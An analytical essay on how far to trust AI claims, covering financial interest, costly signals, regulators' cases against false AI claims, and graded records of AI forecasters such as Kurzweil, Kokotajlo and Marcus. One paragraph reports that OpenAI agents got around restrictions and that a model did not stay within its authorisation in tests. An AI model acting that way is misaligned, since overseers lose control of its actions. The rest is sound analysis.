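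The published successes were still informative. The FDA judged 37 of the 48 to be real, so learning that a trial had been published as a success raised the probability that it was one from 51% to 77%. A doctor who dismissed all 48 because drug companies had paid for them would have been wrong about 37, compared with 11 for a doctor who believed them all.

The average effect across many kinds of drugs and devices is smaller. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The funded studies were no worse by the usual standards of trial design, so readers could not have found the bias by looking for sloppy methods. A sponsor can get a better result just by comparing its product with a weak competitor.

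Stock analysts have also been too optimistic. McKinsey reported in 2010 that, over 25 years, analysts had typically forecast earnings growth of 10 to 12% a year for large American companies, when actual growth was about 6%. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of a financial interest, because the average includes analysts with no special tie to the companies. Lin and McNichols (1998) came closer by comparing analysts whose banks had managed a company's share offering with analysts whose banks had not. The tied analysts gave the company better recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts, but their forecasts of near-term earnings were not generally higher, plausibly because everyone would see the actual earnings within a year or two.

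Employers can reward optimism too. Hong and Kubik (2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to make that move.

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because a regulator had a list of them. AI companies have no comparable duty to register their tests in advance, so selective reporting could be worse. But thousands of outsiders can test a released model within days, while hardly anyone can repeat a drug trial. Claims about unreleased models therefore resemble drug trials more than claims about released models do. The finding about analysts probably transfers best, because it depends on how soon anyone can check a forecast. It suggests that an executive's predictions about the 2030s are likely to be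 more biased than a prediction about next spring.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can enforce it. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. A seller who always wants customers to expect as much as possible will say the same thing whether the product is good or bad, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and customers learn nothing from it.

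A costly signal is something a speaker would be much less willing to do if the claim were false. Michael Spence described the idea in 1973, using education as a signal to employers. It separates true claims from false ones under this condition:

cost if the claim is true < gain from being believed < cost if the claim is false

Suppose a supplier would gain $100,000 from convincing a hospital that its software answers 90% of billing questions correctly (all figures are invented). It could offer to pay for every error beyond the 10% that the claim allows. The offer might cost $10,000 if the claim is true and $150,000 if it is false, so only a supplier with working software would make it. A launch event that costs $50,000 either way mostly shows that the supplier can afford it.

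Real signals are rarely that clean. If every supplier with working software made the offer, and a quarter of the others did too because they expected the hospital not to count errors, the likelihood ratio would be 4. With a base rate of 40%, the offer would raise the probability that the claim is true to about 73%.

Statements against the speaker's interest can be informative for a similar reason. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) compared the stock recommendations of investment banks, which want companies as clients, with those of independent research firms. Following the independent firms' buy recommendations earned almost 8 percentage points a year more than following the banks'. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations were better than the independent firms' by about 4.5 points, probably because a bank needs a good reason to risk offending a possible client.

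### When a false claim costs money

Legal penalties can make a false statement expensive. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled with Delphia, an investment adviser that had claimed its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed. According to the SEC, Delphia had no such capability. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

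The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has challenged AI companies' claims to consumers. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC said independent tests found the tool was 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. A final order in August 2025 prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

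All three companies had made claims about the present, so an investigator could check them against the software, the test records or a new test. A failed forecast is not in itself fraud, because honest people make wrong forecasts. A regulator or investor usually has to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast or hid facts that undermined it, and any evidence of that tends to be in private messages.

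American law also gives forecasts special protection. Since 1995, investors have generally been unable to win a lawsuit against a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection doesn't apply to lawsuits brought by the SEC or to initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. A company's prospectus is therefore usually a better source than its chief executive's podcast interviews.

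By the same reasoning, "our software does this today" is more informative than "our software will do this by 2028" if both come from a company that regulators can penalize. But enforcement is inconsistent, and a $225,000 penalty will not deter a company that could raise $50 million with a false claim.

### Interests on every side

Other groups besides AI companies gain from being believed, though writers on hype mostly scrutinise the companies. For each group, the last column of this table gives a statement its members would be reluctant to make, so it deserves extra attention when one of them makes it.

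| Group | Gains from being believed | Statement against its interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Customers, capital, recruits, favourable rules | "Our model can't do this reliably" |
| Chip makers | Orders for more computing power | "Customers already have enough chips" |
| Investors in AI | Higher prices for what they own | "We paid too much" |
| Safety organisations | Donations, influence, access to companies | "This danger is smaller than we thought" |
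| Critics with books and newsletters | Readers and speaking invitations | "The companies were right about this" |
| Academics | Grants, citations, authority | "Industry has made my approach obsolete" |

Investors who have bet on a fall in AI shares have the opposite interest. Sceptics and people who warn about AI can have interests just as specific, though having an interest doesn't make a claimant wrong. Brooks, who doubts that humanoid robots will soon be useful, co-founded a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, run a research institute on that danger and sell a book about it. The mathematicians who warned that AI companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate have their profession's standing to protect.

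METR has fewer financial ties than most. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It can't do much of its work without the companies' cooperation, which gives it an incentive to play down alarming findings, even though such findings make its work seem more important.

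### Jensen Huang announces AGI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Nvidia sells GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that he had already done so once that year. OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra the same month, did not claim to have built AGI.

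Huang's first declaration of AGI, in March, committed him to little. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked Huang whether it was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now", but noted that Fridman had not said the company must last forever. He was thinking of an app that AI agents might build and people might use for a couple of months. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

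In another interview released that week, Huang said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of AI tokens. Nvidia's customers need its chips to produce those tokens. Belief in AGI would help sell the chips whether or not AGI existed, so the declaration gave listeners no reason to raise their estimate. The "zero percent" is more informative because it was unhelpful for a chip seller to say.

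The problem with Huang's declaration is its definition of AGI, which an app with a few months of success could satisfy. That would be a problem even if he didn't sell chips, so his financial interest isn't a reason to reject the declaration. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence against AGI. A company that could plausibly claim such a milestone would normally want to, but Jacobs notes that contracts at OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether AGI has been "achieved", so OpenAI may have had other reasons to avoid the word.

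### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

When executives warn that their own product could be catastrophic, critics often suspect a sales pitch. Prospect argues that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are closer than they look, because both "proclaim the technology's awesome power". *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (Duarte, 2024) introduces a research collection in which some articles treat stories of existential risk as the other side of hype. A warning can also benefit a rich company by attracting regulation that small competitors can't afford to comply with. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on science policy, worries that rules built around a "future fantasy" distract governments from the power that companies already have.

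The timing of the recent warnings adds to the suspicion. In September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of hype over earlier warnings. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the essay, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value.

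But the warnings are much older than the products. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Prospect mentions this to show that the recent panic contains nothing new, but it also counts against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. Some of those who warn have nothing to sell, or have given something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

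Sacrifices like these are good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Kokotajlo's refusal makes it hard to believe that he was advertising OpenAI. It does not show when superintelligence will arrive or what it will do.

Huang opposed Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If fear sold AI as well as the critics suspect, Nvidia might have been expected to support the call. But a slowdown would reduce demand for chips, so self-interest could explain Huang's opposition as easily as it could explain his declaration of AGI.

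In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The decision made headlines, and many researchers called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, but people who dismissed the danger altogether were also wrong, because later models did fill parts of the internet with spam.

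### What a pause or a shelved release adds

A company gives up more money by withholding a finished model than by writing an essay. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models after its agents got around restrictions. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have released the model with a frightening warning and kept the revenue.

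How much these acts add to a claim's credibility depends on how much the company gave up. A model that exceeds its instructions might have driven customers away or led to lawsuits, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. Outsiders also can't verify a pause as easily as they can verify that a product wasn't released. Even if OpenAI gave up as much as it seems, the shelved release mainly supports the claim that this model had a serious defect. It is much weaker evidence for a claim like that of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

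Amodei's essay required less sacrifice from Anthropic. It proposed three steps, two of which depended on other companies or governments. Anthropic committed itself to one, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. That is a real risk, because the evaluators may find something embarrassing. But Amodei made clear that pacing does not mean halting training, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it called "the new leading model". A coordinated slowdown might even benefit a company that is already ahead.

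In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. This too is only an assertion until outsiders can see how much it gave up and when. He also explains that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, so the company recovers part of what it gives up. That benefit may make the practices good policy, but it also weakens them as signals.

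### "Drastically faster" and less than double

Anthropic published two apparently different accounts of AI progress in September 2026. Amodei's essay of 12 September says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, came out on 22 September and says that, by Anthropic's own measurements, AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development.

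Amodei's statement covers the whole industry and gives no number, while the system card covers only Anthropic and sets a threshold of a twofold speed-up. The card also counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, and requires it to be sustained. A change that began in the summer might not meet that requirement yet. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Many people would call a 1.5-times speed-up drastic, though it is less than double.

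METR's later figures show that both could be true. If scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the speed-up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If scores were rising 3 times as fast, the top of METR's range, the same share would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 2.6 times the old rate, well over the threshold.

The documents don't contradict each other, but they leave different impressions, and a reader of only one would have missed something important. Each impression was useful where it appeared. The essay was meant to persuade competitors and governments that the situation was urgent. The system card was part of Anthropic's safety policy, under which faster AI-driven progress can require stronger precautions. There is no public evidence that anyone chose the words for these reasons.

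The card adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", which is easy to mistake for confirmation. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, used five tasks, and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but went further by finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. Yet a finding that AI is speeding up the company's research can excite investors as well as worry regulators, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month.

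METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are believable, but a company that was hiding something would give the same ones. Outsiders can still rely on METR having seen the evidence and reached its own conclusion, which is more than they had in September.

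### How far to discount an interested claim

Having something to gain from being believed is a poor sign of hype on its own, because it is about as common with true claims as with false ones. Google and Musk both stood to gain from their claims, but Minerva's score on MATH was real, while the million robotaxis Musk promised did not exist.

Asking what the claimant gains from being believed is less useful than asking what they would have said if the claim were false. If they would have said exactly the same thing, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should keep the probability they had before hearing it. Many people lower it instead, but they would need an additional reason to do so, such as a company's refusal to allow a cheap test that it could easily pass if the claim were true.

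A claimant's interest in being believed is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim. For Anthropic's speed-up, that evidence could be the findings of an evaluator with access to internal data, statements in a prospectus that the company can be sued over, or its next models' scores on tests it doesn't control.

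## How much does a forecaster's past record tell us?

People with something to gain from a claim may still have a good record of predictions, and a record is easier to check than a motive. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described how AI might develop in each of the next five years. When his AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a volunteer on the project recommended it in *Introducing AI 2027* by saying of the earlier post, "He got it all right." In the next paragraph, the volunteer admits three errors. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came. To decide how far to trust the new scenario, a reader would also need to know how many predictions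 the old one contained and whether other people could have made them just as well.

### What a usable record requires

A record of predictions can support a new claim if it meets four conditions:

1. It includes every prediction the person made, or every one on a list fixed in advance.
2. The wording and the rules for judging it were public before the outcome.
3. Someone with no stake in the result does the grading.
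4. The score comes with a comparison, namely what a simple rule such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue" would have scored on the same questions.

Without the first condition, a forecaster may make fifty predictions and remember only the ten that came true. The fourth condition is the easiest to forget, because 90% looks like a good score even when a simple rule would have scored 95%. None of the best-known records on AI meets all four conditions.

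### Luck and small samples

If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them would get all five right. The public mostly hears about forecasters like those 31, because journalists want to interview people whose predictions came true. This is an example of survivorship bias. To judge whether a forecaster was merely lucky, we need to know how many other people made predictions.

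A short record also makes people look better or worse than they are. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight of his major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. If we count "on track" as right, which is generous, and leave out the four predictions without a verdict, he was right on three out of four.

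Suppose a forecaster got three out of four predictions right. A reader had expected him to be right half the time, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen him get five out of ten right. Combining the two records gives eight right out of 14, or 57%. The same calculation gives 70% for someone who was right in 30 out of 40, because a longer record outweighs the starting assumption. That assumption should be the base rate for the kind of prediction in question, not always 50%. For long shots that come true 20% of the time, three out of four would raise the estimate only to 36%, but it would be more impressive because most people's long shots fail.

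Failed predictions also count for less when they share a cause. If the six cities where Elon Musk failed to deliver robotaxis by the end of 2025 count as six separate failures, an estimate that started at 50% falls to 31%. If they count as one, because the same software had to work in every city, it falls only to 45%. Rodney Brooks found that 18 predictions by executives about self-driving cars had failed. Counted separately, they would lower the estimate from 50% to 18%, though they too had causes in common. These failures are a good reason to doubt the next date an executive gives for self-driving cars, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from them that nobody would ever sell driverless rides.

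### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

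The forecasters never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they give a reason for each verdict. But they grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". This caution matters most for the latest batch, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which scores 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half a hit.

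Someone who had answered "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, if a partly fulfilled prediction counts as unfulfilled, which is slightly better than the report's own 48%. The report answers this objection in advance, arguing that most of its predictions concern unlikely events and that a forecaster who always expected nothing unusual would score well without telling anyone anything. This is reasonable, but it depends on how unlikely the events were, and nobody wrote down those probabilities at the time. If well-informed people would have given the events a 20% chance on average, about 14 correct predictions would have been normal and 33 is excellent. If they would have said 50%, 33 is about what coin tosses would produce.

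Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A manufacturer that had acted on the prediction by finding a second supplier would have benefited.

### Kurzweil grades Kurzweil

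In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, together 86%. He rated another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. When volunteers on the forum LessWrong assessed his predictions for the same year, they found them about evenly divided between right and wrong.

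Kurzweil had a financial interest in a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses, including a school that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. But two honest graders could also have disagreed this much. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the write-up of the volunteers' results, suggested several reasons. A charitable grader will accept a vague prediction that a strict grader rejects. "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Misreadings also tend to count against the forecaster, because the misread version of a prediction will usually be false.

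The graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil expected computers to be embedded in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewellery and bodies by 2019. Graders could count this as one failed prediction or as seven predictions, some of which came true. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%, while the organiser of the volunteers' assessment had put it at more than 50%.

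Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 52% false and the rest in between. He did worst on virtual reality, where he expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. One of his best predictions was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption but still have almost every move stored in a database somewhere.

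Some of his defenders think he was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. His predictions for 2019 should then look accurate in 2029 if everything comes ten years late, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and offered it as one way things might go. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

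| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been, from "already generally known" to "prescient, no trend to go off". These were the ones that stood out:

| Prediction | For | Verdict |
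|---|---|---|
| Revenue repays a model's training costs within about a year | 2023 | Among the most impressive |
| The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations | 2024 | Among the most impressive |
| No models much bigger than the previous year's | 2024 | Among the most impressive |
| Hype fades and the growth in chatbot users slows | 2024 | Among the furthest off |
| Lots of new factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Among the furthest off |

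On the last item, the grader found that seven chip factories had opened from 2022 to 2024, but only three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI.

This record is much better than luck could explain, but the grading was informal. It took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project.

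To judge how much Kokotajlo's 2021 post should count in favour of *AI 2027*, Thane (2025) asked him whether well-informed people would have found it obvious at the time. Kokotajlo answered that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him then that it seemed about right. He may therefore have been describing what insiders already expected more than predicting better than they did. The post was just as useful to outsiders in 2021 either way, but by 2025 far more people were following the field closely, so the same knowledge gave him less of an advantage.

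Kokotajlo also said that *AI 2027* attempts a harder forecast than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The earlier scenario mostly extended ordinary progress, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Even in the ordinary part, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading.

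### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus is one of the few sceptics who publish lists of dated predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. The original list, in *Review of past predictions*, had 25 entries, and he gave no score for the eight he was less sure of. One of those eight was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October.

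In nine of the 17 predictions, Marcus expected something to continue, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), copyright lawsuits or the small number of cities with driverless cars. In most of the others, he expected something not to happen. The predictions were not all trivial at the time, because Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus wrote his list partly in reply.

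Marcus's score also depends on who grades it. He considered all seven of his main predictions for 2024 essentially right, but a critic he had asked to review them gave him about 3.25 out of 7. Marcus had predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models, and the critic counted more than twenty. Marcus had also predicted no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. No GPT-5 appeared in 2024, but the critic thought the new reasoning models were a massive advance under another name. Marcus called the review uncharitable, and at least one other reader sided with him on most points.

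Some of Marcus's claims can hardly turn out wrong. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* quotes him boasting that he warned in 2022 that scaling, the practice of training ever larger models, "would run out". The post agrees that it will at some point, but says it clearly hasn't yet. In his own review, Marcus also says that the idea of AI "hitting a wall", a phrase he claims to have coined, has become widespread in the press. Journalists' use of the phrase is evidence that he is influential, but not that he was right.

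Marcus has predicted investors' behavior less accurately than technology, as he admits. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors when he doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. At the end of 2025 he predicted that people would remember it as the year of the "peak bubble", though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026. In *Game over, man* (2026), Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped, and noted that shares in the software company Oracle had lost about 61% since he first used the phrase "peak bubble" in September 2025.

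Other prices support Marcus less. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) describes how AI shares carried the stock market to record highs before they fell. Jared's *AI Bubble Update* quotes a columnist's figures showing that chip companies' shares doubled and then fell by 43%, leaving them about 14% above where they started. Prices also jumped again when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, whose resignation had contributed to the fall. Marcus gave no index, size or date for the fall, so people can still argue about whether he was right. His prediction that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections was a clearer success. According to NHPR, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and fewer new data centres.

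The largest attempt to grade Gary Marcus's claims, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), used Claude and ChatGPT to assess 2,218 claims from 474 of his posts. The models found him right more often than wrong, and most accurate when he was specific and technical. Grading so many claims avoids picking out famous successes or blunders, but models can be poor graders. When the reader who assessed Kokotajlo's post had OpenAI's o3-mini grade some of the same predictions, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. It had no web access, though, and newer models may well do better. The audit of Marcus also stopped in March 2026, before the fall in share prices.

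### Predicting that little will happen

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) graded a wider sample of twelve predictions by various people about a single year, 2025. She judged only one correct. It came from a sceptic, Marcus, who had said that no single AI system would manage more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. She judged another partly correct and the other ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated it.

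As Taylor points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to be optimists, so the sample can't show how often AI predictions fail in general. But someone who answered "no" to each of the ten optimistic predictions would have been right about nine of them without knowing anything about AI. One of the nine predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI announced such a solution about eight months after that deadline.

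Scoring a forecaster against a baseline corrects for this. The baseline can be a simple rule or the probability that a crowd of forecasters gave on the same day. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's gain on each question is the baseline's squared error minus their own.

Suppose the baseline gives a 95% chance that AGI won't arrive this year, and a sceptic says 99%. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic gains 0.0025 − 0.0001, or 0.0024. If it does, the sceptic loses about 0.078, which would cancel out 32 such successes. Now suppose the baseline gives some new capability a 20% chance and an optimist says 60%. The optimist gains 0.48 if it arrives and loses 0.32 if it doesn't, so the optimist gains on average if predictions like this come true more than 40% of the time. One such success gains as much as 200 of the sceptic's. A sceptic can gain just as much by giving a low probability to something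 the crowd thinks likely.

How good a forecaster like Marcus looks therefore depends heavily on the baseline. He did very well in 2025 compared with a person who believed Musk, but may have done almost no better than a cautious forecaster who also expected no AGI and more hallucinations. We can't calculate his advantage over either one because he gave levels of confidence instead of probabilities.

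Bets require people to commit to odds, but we may learn more about one side than the other. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of the same ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage breaks even only if the chance of success is at least 91%. If he loses, he was probably overconfident, but we will learn little about Marcus, since anyone who put the chance below 91% should have been willing to take Marcus's side.

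Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a riskier sceptical prediction in 2022, when they offered to bet at even odds that at most one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records the list, which included a score above 80% on every part of the MMLU benchmark and a training run whose compute would cost $1 billion to rent. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early. Their prediction was wrong, but it was more informative than most of the correct ones on Marcus's list.

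Forecasters can also avoid easy successes by predicting in pairs. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Many more or fewer successes would suggest that she tends to expect too little or too much of AI.

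### Other subjects and longer periods

A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. From 2018 to 2024, the State of AI Report scored 75% on companies' products and adoption and 63% on research, with half credit for partly correct predictions, but only 38% on investment. However, there were only ten predictions about companies and four about investment. If we allow for this by again starting from an assumed record of ten predictions at 50%, the estimates are about 63% for companies and 46% for investment, and the gap shrinks from 37 points to 16.

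The other records suggest a similar pattern. Kokotajlo's grader had the impression that his technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and Marcus predicted the flaws of language models better than the behavior of their funders. Knowing a lot about neural networks doesn't help predict deals and share prices, which depend on interest rates, elections and other people's moods.

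Forecasters' records also get worse the further ahead they predict. Kokotajlo's score fell from 83% to 56% between the first and third years of his story, and Kurzweil's predictions did much worse over twenty years than over ten. Kokotajlo's grader compared him with the novelist Isaac Asimov. On a scale from 0 to 2, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and Asimov 0.82, but the grader considered the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked much further ahead, 36 years on average. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their views on risks by 2100.

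Sceptics have the same difficulty over long periods. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among its five case studies, alongside Kurzweil. In the 1960s Dreyfus argued that AI research was heading for trouble, and much of it stalled in the following decade. He also mocked the chess programs of the time, and one of them beat him in 1967. His general criticism was a good guide to the 1970s, but ChatGPT would have badly surprised someone still relying on it in 2022.

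Forecasts can go out of date much faster than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* withdrew a forecast for the end of 2026 about two months after it was made. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably.

An excellent record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is weak evidence that someone can predict how AI will affect employment by 2036, because the subject is different and the time span is much longer. A reader should judge the employment prediction almost entirely by how often ten-year predictions about jobs come true, but nobody has yet collected enough of those predictions to estimate that rate.

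## Is the claim about what AI can do or about what it will change?

The claim that AI can draft a legal brief needs different evidence from the claim that it will put lawyers out of work, though people often make both at once. The first is a capability claim, about what a system can do under stated conditions. The second is an impact claim, about adoption, productivity, jobs or other effects in the world. Benchmark scores and time horizons are direct evidence only for capability claims. They are indirect evidence for impact claims, since a system that can't do a task won't change how people do it, but many other things have to happen before better test scores lead to a change in the number of jobs.

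### From a test score to a job

The route from capability to effect has roughly seven steps:

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Success in a test | The model can't do the task |
| Reliability | It fails too often, or nobody notices when it fails |
| Product | It costs too much to run, can't reach the customer's data, or breaks the law |
| Adoption | Customers don't trust it or have long contracts for something else |
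| Reorganised work | Managers keep the old procedures, or staff have to check everything |
| Measured productivity | The extra output is work nobody needed, or the statistics miss it |
| Jobs | Demand grows, or employers move people to other work |

A model's accuracy at a task is not enough to work out what it will change. Suppose a model writes correct replies to 95% of an insurer's letters (all figures here are invented). Nobody knows in advance which 5% are wrong, so a clerk has to check every reply. Writing a reply used to take 20 minutes and checking one takes 8, which saves 60% of the time. If letters take up a quarter of a clerk's day, that is 15% of the day. Ten clerks would save the working time of one and a half people. The insurer might then employ fewer clerks, but it might also answer letters faster or let the clerks deal with difficult claims they used to put off.

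A forecast about jobs therefore includes the uncertainty of every earlier step. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction at each of the six steps after the test. If the errors are independent, they typically combine to a factor of about 2.7, so someone who predicts that 10% of jobs will disappear should not be surprised by 4% or 27%. If all six errors go in the same direction, the combined factor is more than 11. Dates also become less certain, because a delay at one step usually delays the steps after it.

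The steps don't always happen in this order. An employer who expects AI to do trainees' work next year may stop hiring trainees now, before the software works or raises measured productivity. Weak productivity figures therefore don't prove that AI has had no effect on jobs.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

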